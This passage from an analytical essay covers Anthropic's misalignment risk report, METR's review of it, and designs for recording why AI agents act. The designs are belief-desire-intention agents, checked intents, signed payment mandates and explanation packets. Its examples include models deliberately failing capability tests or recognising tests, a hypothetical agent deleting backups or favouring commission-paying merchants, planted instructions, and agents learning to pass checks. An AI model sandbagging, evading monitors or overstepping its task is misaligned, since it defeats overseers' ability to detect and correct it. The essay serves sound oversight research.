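Anthropic calls the conclusion "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, and reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them. Combining them adds much confidence only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For instance, if Anthropic's assessments tend to miss a certain kind of goal, they may have missed it in earlier models too, which would make those models' good record weaker evidence. The report itself lists reasons for doubt: models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, may recognise tests more often than it believes, or may misbehave only in contexts that are hard to find.

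In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

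A reader can accept that the risk is low even if nobody knows the models' goals, because a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever it is pursuing. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on tests of ability, which a model could deliberately fail. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

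Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the greater access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view. In this case, those scientists can read METR's judgement of the monitoring but not the examples behind it.

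## Why one answer does not supply the other, and designs that record both

Even if METR could publish the examples that Anthropic withheld, outside scientists might not learn what any model was trying to do. Someone with all the logs and weights still has to infer an action's purpose, and can get it wrong even after correctly explaining how the action happened.

### Why neither account entails the other

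An explanation gives the steps behind an action, and an interpretation gives its purpose. The argument that neither entails the other runs as follows:

1. The same steps can serve different purposes. An agent might run one delete command to free space, to honour a customer's request for erasure or to destroy evidence.
2. Different steps can serve the same purpose. The agent could have freed 40 GB by deleting the backups, compressing other files or moving them to another server.
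3. Knowing the steps therefore does not fix the purpose, and knowing the purpose does not fix the steps.

Either the mechanism or the purpose of the loan program that Broniatowski describes could change without the other. A bank could replace the neural network with a simple formula and still recommend loans. It could also keep the network unchanged and sell the scores to landlords, who would use them to choose tenants.

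An explanation does not entail an interpretation, but it often makes one interpretation more likely than another. For example, if the storage agent looked for a second copy before it deleted the backups, its decision probably depended on whether one existed.

Anyone who thinks of a goal as part of the mechanism will doubt the first premise, because a complete account of the agent's network would then include any goal the agent has. Gilpin and colleagues, whom Broniatowski quotes, define a good explanation as one after which people "can no longer keep asking why". By that standard, too, an account that doesn't identify the goal is incomplete.

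An account of a system's calculations does not establish the designer's purpose or the user's instruction, because these are facts about people. Two developers could release identical files of weights, one for tidying office disks and the other for wiping stolen laptops. The calculations would be the same, so nobody could distinguish the two purposes from an account of them.

For the system's own goal, the objection is largely right. A complete account would cover what the agent does in every situation and how it arrives at each choice, which is more than Armstrong and Mindermann allowed their observer. Two agents that are alike in all of this can hardly have different goals, so the first premise holds only for partial accounts, such as an account of one deletion. But partial accounts are all that anyone has for a large model, and even a complete one would not let anyone identify the goal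 without a rule for recognising it, which Chalmers's propositional interpretability would have to supply. The gap between knowing the mechanism and knowing the system's own goal therefore comes from missing evidence, and the right evidence can narrow it.

### The three readings in numbers

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to find which evidence distinguishes between readings of the deleted backups. For each reading, the investigator multiplies its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that reading is true, then divides by the sum of these products for all the readings.

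Suppose that the three readings start out equally likely, and that each of them makes the log 0.9 likely. The investigator then repeats the task in a copy of the firm's system, with two changes. Labels now mark the files as the only backups, and the employee's message forbids deleting anything the firm needs. An agent that was following the wording now has wording that protects the backups. An agent that had mistaken them for spare copies now has the fact it lacked. An agent that only wants free space has no new reason to stop. All the figures here are invented:

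| Reading | At the start | Chance of the log | After the log | Chance of deletion in the rerun | After a deletion in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the wording | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It mistook the backups for spare copies | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It wanted free space whatever was lost | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The log does not favor any reading, because it has the same 0.9 chance under each, which makes the ratio between those chances 1. What happened in the rerun is 8 times as likely under the free-space reading as under either of the others. A longer log would not necessarily help. If it were so detailed that its exact contents had a one-in-a-million chance under every reading, the ratio would still be 1. But one extra line could help a great deal if it recorded something expected under only one reading, such as a search for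 a second copy.

The agent might instead leave the backups alone in the rerun. The probability of that is 0.2 under the free-space reading and 0.9 under each of the other two, so the free-space reading drops to 0.10 and the others rise to 0.45 each. Those two remain tied because the investigator changed the label and the wording together. The investigator could next keep the new label and restore the original request to remove files nobody uses. Nobody uses the backups, so suppose an agent following the wording would then delete them 80% of the time. Suppose also that an agent that wants space would delete them 80% of the time, and a mistaken agent 10%. If the agent deletes them, the probability that it was following the wording rises from 0.45 to 0.74.

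These results are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. An agent that wanted free space might recognise the copy as a test and delete the backups in only 20% of such reruns. Seeing it leave the backups alone would then lower the probability of the free-space reading from 0.33 to only 0.31. The calculation also divides all the probability among the listed readings, leaving none for a reading the investigator did not think of.

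### Goals that the program reads

Investigators would need fewer reruns if the agent recorded its purpose as it acted. One long-established way to do this is a belief-desire-intention design, which builds the agent around explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The design draws on Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan.

The agent keeps a readable list of its beliefs and another of its goals. Programmers give it a library of plans, each with a condition for its use. In every cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from its inputs and finds a plan that serves one of its goals and whose condition its beliefs satisfy. It commits to that plan and carries out the next step. It drops the plan if the goal is met or becomes impossible.

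A storage agent of this kind might store a false belief that the backup folder has a second copy, a goal of freeing 40 GB, and a plan to delete duplicates that applies only to folders with a second copy. That record would show that the deletion was a mistake. It is strong evidence because the program reads these entries when it chooses what to do. Without the false belief, the plan would not have applied and the agent would not have deleted the folder.

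Engineers have built such agents for decades, but the design suits tasks whose relevant facts and plans a programmer can list in advance. That is much harder for requests in ordinary language and disks full of unfamiliar files. A developer could have a language model fill in the entries, for instance by turning a folder listing into "a second copy exists". The entry would still control the deletion, but it would not show why the model wrote it. If the model also chose the action and wrote down a goal only for the record, the entry would have no more effect on the action than any other line in a log.

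### Checking actions before they take effect

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) addresses a different worry, that an agent may act before anyone can object. In this design, a program can perform any calculation but cannot send an email, pay a refund or delete a file. It can only produce an "intent", a short record of the proposed action, its target, its parameters and its context. A separate interpreter checks the record against a set of rules and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. The interpreter records its decision in a ledger that reveals tampering before any action takes place.

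McCann justifies the design with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can decide. The theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way. Staying within a refund limit is one such behavior. By contrast, a computer can always determine whether a single proposed refund of $620 exceeds a limit of $500.

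The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program stays within its limit, as the tool soid did for small driving programs. Checking proposals one at a time gives a full guarantee only for rules about single actions. A rule that the firm must always keep one usable copy of its data is harder to enforce, because an agent could overwrite one copy on Monday and delete the other on Tuesday. The interpreter would catch this only if somebody had included the number of remaining copies in the context. McCann accepts that a program can carry out a harmful plan if the rules permit each action in the plan.

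McCann's "intent" is also not a purpose in the sense used here. The storage agent would propose deleting the folder under all three readings, so the ledger would be a more trustworthy log but would leave each reading at 0.33. Programs in McCann's language do state their objectives, but he classes those statements as metadata rather than executable code, so they do not steer the program the way goals steer a belief-desire-intention agent.

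McCann built the language and checked 454 theorems about it by computer. He tried it on a simulated workload of 200 refund requests, from which an agent produced 847 proposals. The interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. He then raised the refund limit from $500 to $1,000, applied it to the stored proposals, and found that it would have allowed 89 of the 312 denied proposals. This method previews a rule change without rerunning the agent, but it does not show what the agent would have done next if those 89 proposals had gone through.

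### What the user approved

Payment companies have a more immediate reason to record purpose, since an agent that buys the wrong thing leaves somebody with the bill. Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals with this through "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and how it may pay. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the process has these steps:

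1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts the mandates.
2. A trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows them to the user, who signs.
3. If the user is present, the mandates cover one particular basket. If not, they set constraints, such as a budget, and the agent later signs for a basket that it has assembled.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the constraints for the purchase, and the payment companies check those for the payment. They must use conventional software with fixed rules, because the agent itself could be an attacker.
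5. Each side returns a signed receipt. In a dispute, the documents are evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

This is much better evidence of an instruction than a chat log. It dates from before the purchase, the user has confirmed it, and neither the agent nor the merchant can change it afterwards without being noticed.

A signed mandate is better evidence of what the user authorized than of what the user wanted. An earlier version of AP2 lists two things that existing payment systems cannot establish: whether the user gave the agent authority for a particular purchase, and whether the agent's request reflects what the user meant. Mandates work well for the first. But the agent drafts them from its own understanding of the task, and the specification leaves open how it reaches that understanding. Suppose a user asks for something nice for a father who likes walking, for about $100.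 The agent drafts a mandate for boots costing up to $150, and the user signs without reading it closely. A $149 pair then passes every check, even though the user asked for something around $100.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification for proving authorisation, has the same limit. It offers evidence that an agent's actions stayed within the scope a person delegated. An agent that preferred merchants who paid it a commission could stay within that scope every time.

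Google and Mastercard have contributed both specifications, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for standards that replace passwords. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines what the user has authorised and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The work is at an early stage. In March 2026 Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into its agent payment service within months. The Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remained unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, was still developing a way to share what a consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets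 Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. Those transactions are not evidence that mandates work, because an agent can buy things without a signed mandate.

### Plans and actions in one packet

A mandate covers one purchase. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for agents of any kind, called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It would contain a summary of the agent's plan and the alternatives it rejected, references to the information it used, its tool calls and their results, any safety rules it triggered, and timestamped signatures.

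Software would check each packet before releasing the agent's decision. It would confirm the signatures, compare the packet with the original log, and test whether the plan and the recorded actions agree closely enough. It would also look for unequal treatment of different groups. If any check failed, the software would alert a person and undo the decision.

This could work well for an agent that answers questions, since the software can hold back a bad answer. It is less suited to an agent that deletes files. The packet includes the results of tool calls, so the agent has already made those calls by the time the software checks the packet, and nobody can restore a deleted file that had no other copy. An agent could also meet the threshold for agreement despite taking a harmful step. Suppose agreement means the share of logged actions that appear in the plan, and the software requires 75%.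 An agent that carries out four planned steps and one unplanned deletion scores 80% and passes.

The packet would record more about purpose than McCann's ledger, but it would give little evidence of why the agent deleted the backups. Raza and colleagues describe the packet's record of intent as "inferred", so somebody or something has already interpreted the behaviour before the investigator sees it. As evidence of the agent's beliefs, the packet would hold references to the information the agent retrieved. These references could prove which folder listing the agent read, but not whether it concluded from the listing that the backups were spare.

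Raza and colleagues did not build or test a working system. Chaduvula and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, used the packet to organise their study of agent logs. They used GPT-5 to check the logs for six faults, one of which was acting in a way that did not fit the task's goal. GPT-5 flagged this fault in 63% of failed airline runs, but also in 42% of successful ones and in both successful web runs. Because the flag was only 1.5 times as common in failed airline runs as in successful ones, it is weak evidence that a run failed. Even a correct flag shows only that the agent's actions did not fit the goal it was given, not what the agent was pursuing instead.

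### Keeping explanations available

Records lose much of their value if nobody can make sense of them when an auditor asks. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes tracking this problem over time, mainly by measuring the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation meets a set standard. The standard combines how much of the output the most influential inputs account for, how well two attribution tools agree, and whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week.

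Pathak applied the measure to a fraud-detection model that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Over 12 months, the share of poorly explained decisions rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the model's accuracy stayed at about 98%, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change.

The rest of the case study is hard to rely on. Pathak reports that the score breached its limit in week 52, roughly as forecast, but the limit was 0.25 and the score that week was 0.23. At the forecast rate of 0.008 a week, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit by week 36, not week 50 as reported. Pathak also attributes 0.18 of the 0.23 to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume and so could add 0.12 at most. Pathak sampled large transactions more heavily, which may be part of the reason, but then 0.23 is not the share of all decisions.

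TRACE does not record purpose. It also does not establish that an explanation is true, since two attribution tools can agree and both be wrong about the model. Pathak leaves language models to future work, so TRACE is untested for agents.

### Four failures

The designs differ most clearly in how they would handle particular failures. For the storage agent, a fault might be a junction that leads a delete command into the wrong folder. A bad specification might be a rule that lets the agent remove anything nobody has opened for 90 days. With a wrongly generalised goal, the agent would have learned to prefer free space. In a hijacking, an attacker would plant text in a file instructing the agent to delete the backups.

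| Design | Fault | Bad specification | Wrongly generalised goal | Hijacked instruction | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs, goals and plans | Shows up if the agent checks the result against its beliefs | Visible in the stored goal or plan, but the agent still carries it out | Hidden if a trained model supplies the entries | Shows the new goal; stops it only if rules limit who can set goals | Yes, mainly in hand-built systems |
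| McCann's checked proposals | Missed if it occurs after approval | Enforced as written | Blocks only what the rules forbid | Blocks only what the rules forbid | On simulated refund requests |
| Signed mandates | Rejects a basket that breaks the constraints | The user may notice it before signing | Missed within the constraints | Limits the damage to what the constraints allow | Draft standards, with adoption under way |
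| Minimal Explanation Packet | Tool errors and unplanned steps appear | Missed if the plan and actions agree | Missed if the stated plan is plausible | May show the planted text and an unplanned step | To organise a study of test logs |
| TRACE | Only if it makes explanations worse | Missed | Missed | Missed | One reported fraud model |

The column for the wrongly generalised goal is the weakest. A fault or a hijacking usually leaves a mismatch between two records, such as an approved folder and a different one that is now empty. An agent with a wrongly generalised goal may leave no mismatch, because its proposal, plan and action can all agree. The rerun was also most informative for this failure, so none of these records replaces the experiment.

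When a specification is bad, the record can be accurate and show the agent doing what somebody approved. To find the error, someone who knows what the rule was supposed to achieve has to read the rule, either before or after the agent acts on it. A mandate at least shows the user the rule in time to change it.

Combining designs would help with some of the gaps. Checked proposals could stop a forbidden deletion before it happened, while a packet kept the plan and the folder listing for the investigator. The combination would require more storage and review, and its records would contain more private data.

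### Whether a declared purpose is the real one

A declaration is evidence of a purpose to the extent that the agent would be less likely to make it if the declaration were false. Suppose the storage agent wrote "removing duplicates" before it deleted the backups. An agent that had mistaken the backups for duplicates might write this 90% of the time. But an agent that wanted free space might write it 70% of the time, because it learned from text in which people usually justify deletions that way. If the two readings were equally likely beforehand, the declaration would raise the probability of a mistake from 50% to only 56%.

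Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed, so that reviewers can see where the two differ. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) relays a warning that disclosing a model's reasoning may create an illusion of explainability. A packet full of signatures could strengthen that illusion, even though signatures do not prove that the signed statements are true.

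Having another program write the declaration would avoid some of this. Leue and colleagues point out that the system giving the explanation can be separate from the one being explained. A separate program has no incentive to make the agent look good, but it has only its observations to work from, so its account of the agent's purpose is another inference from behaviour.

It is more useful to ask for declarations that somebody can check. Before deleting a folder as a duplicate, the agent could be required to name the location of the other copy, so that ordinary software could compare the files. For the backups, the comparison would fail and the deletion would stop, whichever reading was right. The agent's answer could also help show which reading was right. An agent that had made an honest mistake would probably name the folder with the similar name, while one that had never considered whether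 a copy existed might name an unrelated folder.

Even a checkable declaration can lose its value if developers train on the results of the checks, as the admissions of Marks and colleagues' model did. Agents rewarded for passing the packet's checks could learn to write plans that pass, whatever they were pursuing. To keep the declarations useful as evidence, developers should therefore keep at least some of the checks out of training.
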